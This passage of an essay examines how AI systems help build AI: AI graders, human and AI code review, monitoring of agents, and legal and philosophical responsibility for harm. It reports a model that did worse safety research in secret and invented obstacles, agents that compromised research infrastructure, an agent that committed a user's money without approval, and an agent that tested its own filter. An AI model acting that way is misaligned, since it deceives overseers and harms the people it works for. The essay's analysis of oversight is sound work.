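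Developers often grade a new model with an older one from the same company, so a grader's bias towards related models matters as much as its bias towards itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Among judges built on Qwen, nine of twelve pairings showed a preference for another Qwen-based model.

These studies did not train anything on the judgments they measured, but the training formula suggests what would happen if someone did. Only differences between answers count, so a grader that gave every answer from its successor an extra point would change nothing. But some of the successor's answers will be closer than others to what the grader would have written. If those consistently score slightly higher, training will make them more common, as it did with the advice to see a doctor. The successor would then inherit some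 of the grader's standards, even if its training data contained nothing the grader had written.

The standards may also be poor. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some AI judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

### Who decides what a principle means

On one reading of this delegation, the result is still the work of the people who write the principles. They decided what the model should be like, and the grader applies their decision to cases they have no time to consider. This is Coyne's idea of extending the designers' judgment. Bai and colleagues make a good argument for this view. Every developer has to choose principles, even if they stay hidden, and ten written sentences are easier to inspect and revise than tens of thousands of ratings. If the model turns out too timid, the developer can change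 a sentence and train again without hiring anyone.

On the other reading, general principles leave the important choices to the grader. For example, a grader may have to choose the less dangerous reply to a user who asks how to pick the lock on a garden shed. One reply explains how, another asks whose shed it is, and a third recommends a locksmith. The principle doesn't settle which is best, so the grader's choice determines what the successor learns. Bai and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe their preference model as a distillation of a language model's "interpretations of a set of principles".

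Training models on the same principles with different graders could help decide between these readings. If the finished models behaved alike, the principles would be shaping their behaviour more than the grader. Nobody in these studies trained models this way, but the medical experiment comes close. Eight judges applied the same five criteria to the same answers and still disagreed, each favouring its own. This supports the second reading, at least for the details of behaviour. The general aim is still the developers' work, and so is the outcome of any case that their principles clearly settle. The ruling on the shed is not their work in the same sense, because they neither made it nor knew what it would be.

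That doesn't in itself give the grader authority to make such rulings. In Coyne's account, raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgments. Since an AI grader represents nobody, it can at most extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence, and either way the designers need some reason to think it gets things right.

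Developers can leave less to the grader. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and treating each according to its kind, so a company could let a model check facts and keep contested questions of value for people. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel could also show where a principle is too vague. If a Claude, a Gemini and a Qwen grader apply the same principle to the shed example and choose three different replies, the company knows it has not yet decided the matter and can add the case to its principles before training starts.

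## Whether people still check the work

An engineer who cannot predict what an AI agent will do can still treat it as a tool by checking its work and rejecting bad results. But checking takes time, and agents have greatly increased the amount of work to check.

Anthropic's typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people spend the same hours on review as before, each line gets an eighth of the time it used to. To review each line for as long as before, an engineer who used to spend five hours a week on review would need forty, a full working week.

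People can skim routine changes, read the risky ones closely, and review code in the hours they used to spend typing it. This has not been enough at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor its agents all day, which its human staff would not tolerate. It could also widen the gap by producing more work to check while staff lose their first-hand knowledge of the code. Staff could use the time they save on coding to review work, but a company could also use that time to make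 models more capable.

### Nearly three times the code

No leading lab publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce, so the best evidence on how closely people check the work comes from open-source projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in public. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others.

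Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because the first figure is a median across contributors and the second pools all pull requests. Still, it is what one would expect if the time for review had barely changed.

About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use still got at least one review from another person, the same share as in early 2024. The share for those with signs of AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

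Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and a reviewer can read carefully without writing anything. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat the decline as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people understand less. Commercial labs may review their code differently from open-source projects.

### How well people catch errors

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people are poor at supervising automation that usually works. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a system can make it harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge lose skills they no longer practise.

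Recent experiments suggest that this applies to programmers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these skills. An engineer who has known a codebase for years starts with a big advantage over someone learning a new library, but that advantage shrinks as agents rewrite the code.

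People also get used to approving what an AI asks to do. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage doesn't show how common this fatigue is, since most requests may be harmless. A better test would include requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

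Anthropic responded by having classifiers, models that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, handle some of the approvals. This is safer than switching off the requests, as some users had done to avoid the interruptions, but it means that no person decides whether to allow the commands a classifier approves.

In experiments that Mosier and colleagues published in 1996, people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. This gives some support for keeping the tool framing as a rule, because engineers who know they will answer for an agent's code may read it more carefully, though they still need enough time to read it.

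### What an AI reviewer catches

Labs have responded to the volume of work by using AI to check AI. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them.

These bugs had got past engineers whom Anthropic describes as among the best in the world at building such systems, so catching a third is a good result. Claude would have missed the other two thirds. The figure also leaves out false alarms, each of which an engineer has to spend time dismissing.

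How much an AI reviewer helps depends on how people respond to it. Suppose engineers catch 90 of every 100 bugs and Claude catches a third of the remaining ten. About seven get through instead of ten. If the engineers relax because Claude is also checking, and catch only 80, about 13 get through, which is more than without Claude. If Claude still catches a third of what they miss, its review reduces the number of bugs that get through only when the engineers catch more than 85. Claude might catch more than a third of the extra bugs, though, because the bugs a distracted engineer misses are probably easier to find than those an attentive one misses.

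Some OpenAI staff say they already rely heavily on AI to read code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, said staff have little choice but to ask one copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, but they describe the situation in which relying on AI reviewers is riskiest.

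### One action in 47,000

Code review checks a finished change. An agent can also do damage while it works, for example by deleting files, so labs monitor individual actions too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to measure this oversight.

About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programming forum. Monitoring covered 100% of agents' actions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the monitor examines each action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second monitor reads agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Around 50 of these, the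 highest priorities, go to people.

The meaning of "one in 47,000" depends on what counts as an action. IT之家 describes the total as more than a billion agent decisions in a month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. That pace is plausible for single steps, such as running a command or editing a file, but far too fast for whole tasks. If a long task takes 500 steps and blocks are spread evenly, about 1% of such tasks include a blocked action, which sounds much less reassuring than 0.002% of actions.

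The rate also combines the agents' behaviour with the monitor's performance:

share blocked = harmful share × detection rate + harmless share × false alarm rate

One in 47,000 of a billion actions is about 21,000. If there were no false alarms and the monitor caught every harmful action, the agents attempted about 21,000 harmful actions and completed none. If the monitor caught only a tenth, they attempted about 210,000 and completed about 190,000. The published rate is the same in both cases, so a fall next year could mean either that the agents had improved or that the monitor had got worse.

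The figure shows that the monitor is in use and that false alarms are rare, since they cannot outnumber the blocks, but it provides very little information about how much harm gets through. Measuring that requires running known examples of misbehaviour past the monitor and counting how many it catches. Park writes that verifying Anthropic's oversight figures would take published detection rates for such examples and independent outside testing. Chan and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the organisation's research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the attempt.

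Better detection also produces more alerts for people to read. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* notes that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Monitoring also costs money, and Anthropic found that one kind of real-time classifier could add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic avoids overwhelming people by sending them only 50 transcripts a week, but it relies on software to pick the right 50.

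The review test is whether people *can* check the work, which depends on how much they would have to read. At ten minutes each, the 100,000 flagged transcripts would keep about 400 people busy full-time. A large company could afford that, so leaving most of them unread is a choice, just as John chose to throw away the treadmill's booklet. Anthropic can check any one decision but not all of them, because checking a billion a month would take more than 17,000 people, even at ten seconds each.

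### Worse work without saying so

Spot checks work best when poor work is easy to recognize. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose this, which is much harder to detect. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the lower rate on safety work to Astra's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause.

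When its completion rate fell from 16% to 10%, Astra completed over a third fewer tasks. Someone who looked at one failed task would probably conclude that it was too hard, because Astra failed most tasks under either framing. The difference becomes clear only when someone compares many matched tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

Astra's performance varied with what the work was supposedly for, whereas an ordinary malfunction doesn't depend on the purpose of the job. The person who set the purpose therefore could not count on the model to serve it, and the earlier model had given no reason to expect this. Reviewers were also in a weak position, because they rely partly on an agent's account of what went wrong, and invented obstacles make that account misleading.

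OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. It would also have been easier to reconcile with the tool framing, because a refusal leaves people to decide whether to drop the task, rewrite it or do it themselves. If the model quietly underperforms instead, they may abandon a promising idea because they think it has failed.

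Defenders of the tool framing can reply that a trained disposition is still a product defect. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI designed and ran. A model that works badly only on safety research is defective, just as a car is defective if its brakes fail only in the rain. Talk of "doubts" doesn't change this, since a spam filter also treats messages differently according to their content, and nobody thinks it disapproves of them. OpenAI was able to measure the problem, and it can change the training or withdraw the model.

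This reply is convincing about responsibility. Köhler's police dog may hang back from some jobs and not others, and its trainer still has to deal with that. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the word "tool". Researchers who use Astra on safety work have to consider whether it has made up an explanation, much as a manager might with an employee who disliked an assignment. A mechanic who inspects faulty brakes doesn't have to wonder that about the car.

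The finding may also apply to AI code review. If a lab uses the same model to write and review safety code, the same problem could make it worse at both. OpenAI tested coding, not review, so this is only a possibility. A lab could investigate it by planting identical bugs in safety code and other code and comparing how many its AI reviewer finds in each.

### Testing the people instead of the code

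Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to find out whether the people who approve AI's work understand it. They compare the audit to the oral examination at the end of a doctorate.

Outside auditors would work at the lab for months, with access to its code and documents. They would choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or the conclusions of an experiment. A single contribution might include hundreds of pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

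Those people would get short notice of a meeting lasting perhaps ninety minutes. They could use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors would ask how the contribution works, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They would expect a thorough grasp of the design, the software's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands. No one person would need to know everything, as long as someone in the room could answer on each important point.

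The result would be a pass, a conditional pass with gaps to fix, or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to roll back affected releases. The people in the meeting would face no disciplinary action, because otherwise they would have a strong reason to hide what they didn't know.

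A lab would need only a modest number of audits to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% would take about 90 audits. For rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors look for warning signs, such as a team that has stopped commenting on its agents' code.

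Nobody has tried this at a leading lab, and the grading rules are untested. Teams might cram before the meeting, so the notice would be short and the auditors would look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access might hesitate to fail it. A lab in a close race would also have reason to weaken the rules, so Bodkin and colleagues think a legal requirement on all the labs would work best.

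Bodkin and colleagues argue that people need to understand the code even if AI reviewers can find the bugs, because nobody has shown AI review to be adequate by itself. They are right about the evidence for AI review, but nobody has shown human understanding to be adequate either, and the engineers whose bugs caused the claude.ai incidents presumably understood their code quite well.

Understanding matters more for deciding whether to refuse a change. A team that failed a comprehension audit would have the authority to refuse its agents' work but not the knowledge to do so well. An audit could therefore show whether the work passes the review test, which the number of approvals cannot.

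### Evaluators inside the labs

Some outside evaluators already have the kind of access that these audits would need. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

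OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this access can disagree with a company using its own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review was subject to the same redaction terms as METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace.

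METR has the right to disclose a redaction, so readers can learn that evidence is missing. But they can't judge that evidence themselves and have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

Six people also can't review the work of 30,000 agents, but they can test the company's own checks, for example by measuring how much known misbehaviour its monitor catches. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators verify its safety practices, report incidents and track its oversight figures. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic's commitment nor OpenAI's includes testing whether staff understand the work they approve. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal power over the bank, while these evaluators are there by agreement with the company they examine.

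## Whether a responsibility gap opens

When AI systems help build a model, and people neither foresee nor check everything those systems do, the model may harm someone through a fault that nobody chose or noticed. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for the harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Others think people remain responsible, though they disagree about who is responsible and for what.

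### A wrong dose and its causes

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of an adult painkiller to give a small child. The chatbot recommends two tablets, the adult dose, and the child ends up in hospital. The company that built the model investigates and finds four causes.

An engineer had asked a coding agent for a filter to remove incorrect medical advice from the training data. The agent's filter checked doses in milligrams but skipped doses in tablets. The agent had also written the tests, which all used milligrams, so the filter passed.

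A researcher used an older model to write practice answers about medicines. In a few of them, the model recommended two tablets without asking the patient's age, and the filter missed those answers.

During reinforcement learning, an AI grader scored replies against principles that a policy lead had written. One principle was that replies should be clear and direct. The grader scored replies that named a dose higher than those that first asked the patient's age.

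A manager then approved the release after reading a two-page summary, which another model had written. The summary was correct that the new model had passed 99% of its medical tests, but none of those tests mentioned a child.

### Matthias's argument

The argument for a gap is best known from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. In its usual form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
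2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack this control and knowledge for some of what the machines do.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias argued only for the first two premises. Robert Sparrow later defended the third in a discussion of autonomous weapons, arguing that it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible because it cannot suffer from punishment. Nyholm (2017) summarises Sparrow's argument in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*.

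The first premise reflects how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operator who has learned from the manual what a device will do takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their own house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

To show how learning machines upset this arrangement, Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day an executive waits half an hour for it and misses an important meeting. The lift has been adjusting its own settings, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias thought programmers were gradually turning from coders into creators of "software organisms", whose exact code they don't know and can't check for errors.

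### How well the argument fits a model built by models

Matthias anticipated some of what AI labs now do. He thought designers lost more control with genetic programming, in which one program evolves another, because a layer of machine-written code separates the designers from the product. The company in the example has several such layers between its staff and its chatbot. Subliminal learning adds to the difficulty because a model can pass on a trait that nobody can find by reading the training data.

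But the company had more control than the lift's manufacturer. The filter was ordinary code, so the engineer could have read it and noticed that it skipped tablets. Matthias's hardest cases also involve machines that keep learning after customers start using them, whereas developers normally fix a language model's weights before release. The company could have delayed the release and tested longer.

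The argument is weakest on how much a person has to foresee. Nobody could have predicted this answer to this parent, but anyone who builds chatbots knows that they sometimes get doses wrong. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He wrote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible.

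Yet people are often responsible for harms even when they could foresee only how many would occur. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions about doses each month and gets one in 100,000 dangerously wrong. The company can expect about ten dangerous answers a month, though it can't tell who will receive them. A brewery that knew one bottle in 100,000 contained broken glass could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know which bottles had glass in them.

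Yao (2026) reports in *Acting with AI* that some legal scholars apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that failures are foreseeable as a class even if particular ones are not. Yao agrees that this helps show someone had a duty to take care, but points out that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

The third premise holds for now. The company can retrain or delete the agent that wrote the filter, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a machine could in principle be responsible if it could judge right from wrong, had the information it needed, and controlled its choices, but doesn't claim that any existing system meets these conditions. Adding more models to the process doesn't change this, because grouping machines that can't be blamed doesn't make them easier to blame.

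### Responsibility for taking the risk

If foresight of this general kind is enough, people can be responsible for releasing a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. Köhler argues this about armed robots, and Nyholm about dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Even List, who thinks responsibility gaps are possible, denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

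On this view, blame depends on which risks each person knew about and what they did about them. The engineer is at fault if it was common knowledge at the company that agents write weak tests for their own code. The researcher is at fault if the older model was known to be unreliable about medicines, and the policy lead if earlier graders had rewarded overconfident replies. The manager must have known that a two-page summary leaves things out, and could have asked what the tests covered. The company is at fault for letting its chatbot recommend doses without testing it on questions that parents were certain to ask.

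Responsibility is harder to assign if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the company had tested thousands of questions about children and the chatbot still gave one dangerous answer. If the product does enough good to justify the remaining risk, releasing it was not reckless. A rival might have taken the same care and been luckier. Nyholm reports a similar argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses a self-driving car creates the same risk, and only luck separates those whose cars hit someone from the rest.

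Responsibility for risk therefore covers most of what Matthias thought nobody could answer for, but leaves out harm that occurs despite proper precautions.

### Supervisors and collaborators

Nyholm himself answers that machines rarely act alone. He describes an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the responsibility lies with the adult, who started the robbery and is ready to step in and give orders. Nyholm thinks people have a similar relationship with self-driving cars and military robots. The machine may do most of the work, but people set its goals, supervise it, and can stop or update it.

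To find out who is responsible, he would ask who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. These can be different people. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. After a fatal crash the same year, Tesla insisted that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

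In the example, the engineer directed the coding agent, the researcher directed the older model, and the policy lead's preferences guided the grader. The manager could have stopped the release. All four have some responsibility under Nyholm's questions, but the company is most clearly responsible because it set the overall goal, monitors the chatbot and can still change it. Nyholm doesn't offer a formula for dividing responsibility among them.

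His account works less well for the agent that wrote the filter. The adult in the bank is present throughout the robbery, but the engineer stopped supervising the agent once the filter was finished, perhaps a year before the child fell ill. The company's continuing control over the chatbot partly makes up for this. Nyholm also accepts that a real gap could open if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it. OpenAI was able to shut down its training service in July 2026, but only after agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

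### The company as an agent

List starts from disasters that involved no AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, because a well-organised company has its own goals and procedures, can consider moral objections and change what it does, and can pay a fine.

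The company's staff are responsible only for the parts they played. List distinguishes people who carry out an action, people who authorise it, and people who design the system. The engineer and the researcher carried out the work, the policy lead helped to design the system, and the manager authorised its release. Each may have made a small mistake, but even together these mistakes may seem too minor to account for a child in hospital. On List's view, the company can be responsible for the rest. It had no procedure for checking which patients the medical tests left out, and no individual was at fault for that.

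List goes further and suggests that sufficiently autonomous AI systems could one day be responsible in the same way. He argues that parents help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Until machines reach that point, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if some person or organisation takes full responsibility for them. Otherwise people could delegate risky decisions and then claim that "the algorithm did it".

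This extension to machines is more doubtful. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations and AI agents are too different for one to serve as a model for the other. One obvious difference is that corporations consist of people, who can understand an accusation and feel ashamed. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to be moral asks too much of current technology. It adds that transferring responsibility to an organisation works only if there are already good grounds for holding organisations responsible, in which case AI needs no special rule.

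An AI lab is an organisation, so it can be responsible whether or not its models ever could be. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* applies this idea to groups in which AI does some of the work. The company in the example is still a company when an agent writes its filter, so it can still be responsible for the result.

### Compensation without blame

Matthias discussed moral and legal responsibility together and concluded that the makers of learning machines could escape both. But a business can be legally responsible without being morally responsible. Under strict liability, which already applies in the food industry, it has to pay for the harm it causes even if it did nothing wrong. List suggests strict liability for harm caused by AI systems that cannot be responsible themselves. This would give owners and operators a reason to make their systems safe and to insure against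 the remaining risk.

This would cover the case that responsibility for risk leaves out, where the company tested thoroughly and the child still came to harm. The company would pay the family's costs without anyone having to prove negligence, and the four employees would owe nothing.

John Danaher has argued that money may not be enough. As Nyholm reports, Danaher thinks that people who suffer harm generally want to see someone punished, and that robots could create a "retribution gap" in which nobody deserves punishment. The parents might well want someone punished. But their anger doesn't show that anyone is guilty, and it would be unfair for a court to punish an employee just to satisfy them.

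The parents also have a claim to an explanation, which the company can give even if nobody is to blame. The engineer can say what the agent's instructions were, and the manager can say why the summary seemed sufficient. This kind of answerability depends on good records. List describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which, like a flight recorder, would log what a machine senses and does. An AI lab's equivalent would include a record of which model wrote each piece of training data and which version of the grader scored it.

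### Many hands

Some of the difficulty in the example has little to do with AI. Suppose a junior programmer had written the filter, contractors had written the practice answers, human raters had preferred direct replies, and an assistant had summarised the tests. The child would still have received the wrong dose, and it would still be hard to say who was responsible, because many people had each contributed a little. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and the ferry disaster is an example of it.

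Now suppose a single developer builds the chatbot at home, using agents for everything. There is only one person to consider, so if that person took every reasonable precaution and still could not have foreseen the harm, the problem is a responsibility gap.

A company can reduce the problem of many hands by naming one person to answer for each release and recording who decided what. This does not help with a responsibility gap, because naming someone does not give them knowledge that nobody has. Closing a gap takes better tests, less delegation, or an agreement about who will pay.

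In practice they occur together. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible when something goes wrong. This lets companies confuse the two. A spokesperson might say that the chatbot's answer was impossible to predict, when the real problem was that nobody was assigned to test questions about children.

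### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that it would be unjust to blame people for machines they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, shows how people come to be blamed this way. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its designers.

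Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The operators made a serious mistake, but they made it because of misleading instruments, at a plant whose managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error.

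Elish sees the same pattern in self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person who faced possible criminal charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency.

The manager who approved the chatbot is in a similar position. They signed the release form, so the headline "manager approved dangerous chatbot" would be accurate. But they didn't write the tests, choose what went into the summary, or have time to read the data. Elish's concept doesn't clear the manager entirely, since they could have asked for more information, but it suggests also looking at who decided that two pages were enough and whether the manager could have delayed the release without damaging their career.

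A rule that a person must approve every release can make things worse if that person has no real way to check it, because the company would have someone to blame without being any safer.

### Reasons to keep the word "tool"

Some writers share Nissenbaum's worry about scapegoats and keep the word "tool" so that companies can't blame their machines. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots learn. She also argues that treating robots as persons leads people to misplace responsibility. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and likewise describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

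The choice of words does seem to matter in the example. If the company announces that "the agent overlooked doses in tablets", the agent sounds like a careless employee. "Our software overlooked doses in tablets" makes it plain that the company has to deal with the problem.

There have also been serious proposals to hold machines themselves responsible. In 2017, as List notes, a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they cause. A robot with no money can't compensate anyone, so a company could use this status to avoid paying unless the law also required the company to provide funds or insurance.

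But a company can answer for something that isn't a tool, as the shop owner does for the clerk. Yao points out that California already bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence. Bryson's concern is a good reason to reject legal personhood for today's machines, but a weaker reason to describe them inaccurately.

### Reasons to drop it

The word can also hide choices that people have handed over. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

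Heyneman asked for access to an event, and the agent chose an expensive way to get it, a sponsorship. Treating the agent as merely his tool misses this, because it implies that Heyneman bought the sponsorship himself. Someone who expected an agent to make choices like this would have stopped it from committing money without approval. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent exceeded what the user had authorised, and divide responsibility accordingly.

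The same applies to the wrong dose. If the company sees the agent as the engineer's tool, it will probably ask why the engineer forgot about tablets and tell engineers to be more careful. If it recognises that the agent decided which doses to check, it can require a list of such decisions with every filter and have someone else write the tests.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related proposal that companies treat advanced models as insider risks, like powerful employees (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He argued that a model need not be malicious to pose a risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies should therefore limit what a model can reach, record what it does, and make sure that an authorised person can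 stop it mid-task. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) notes that the proposal followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted in unintended ways.

Nadella also takes a strict view of responsibility. He wrote that a model provider's assurances do not relieve companies of responsibility, and that companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He no longer treats AI as a simple tool, but he still holds people responsible for it. His proposal is mainly for companies that deploy models, though, and Microsoft sells AI to many of them. Their responsibility to use a model carefully doesn't make its developer any less responsible for building it carefully.

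An emergency brake would not have prevented the wrong dose, because nobody saw anything that needed stopping. Two of Nadella's other principles might have prevented it. One is that no model should check its own work, as the coding agent did when it wrote tests for its own filter. The other is that audits should not depend on the model under review. If a person or a separate system had chosen the medical tests independently, the tests would have been more likely to cover children.

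Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models a month earlier. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

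Like Margaryan's call for human control, the code makes sense only for a system that chooses how to do its work. It is meant to make such a system behave more like a tool by leaving the final decision to a person. Whether that person decides well depends on what they know. The manager in the example had full authority to stop the release but approved it.

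## How courts tell instruments from agents

A judge has to decide a claim even when the philosophical question of responsibility is unsettled. Each claim arises under a particular rule, such as the law on misleading customers or on breaking into computers, and that rule determines which facts about the software matter. Judges have therefore been able to decide a series of AI cases without agreeing on what kind of thing an AI system is.

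### The airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said, correctly, that the airline did not accept such claims after the journey. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

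In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada had breached its duty to take reasonable care that the website was accurate.

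The airline would probably have lost even if the tribunal had treated the chatbot as something like a person, because an airline is normally liable for a ticket clerk's carelessness. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

### Who visited Amazon's shop

Only one company could have been responsible for Air Canada's chatbot, but in August 2026 a US appeals court had to decide which of two parties was the user of a piece of software.

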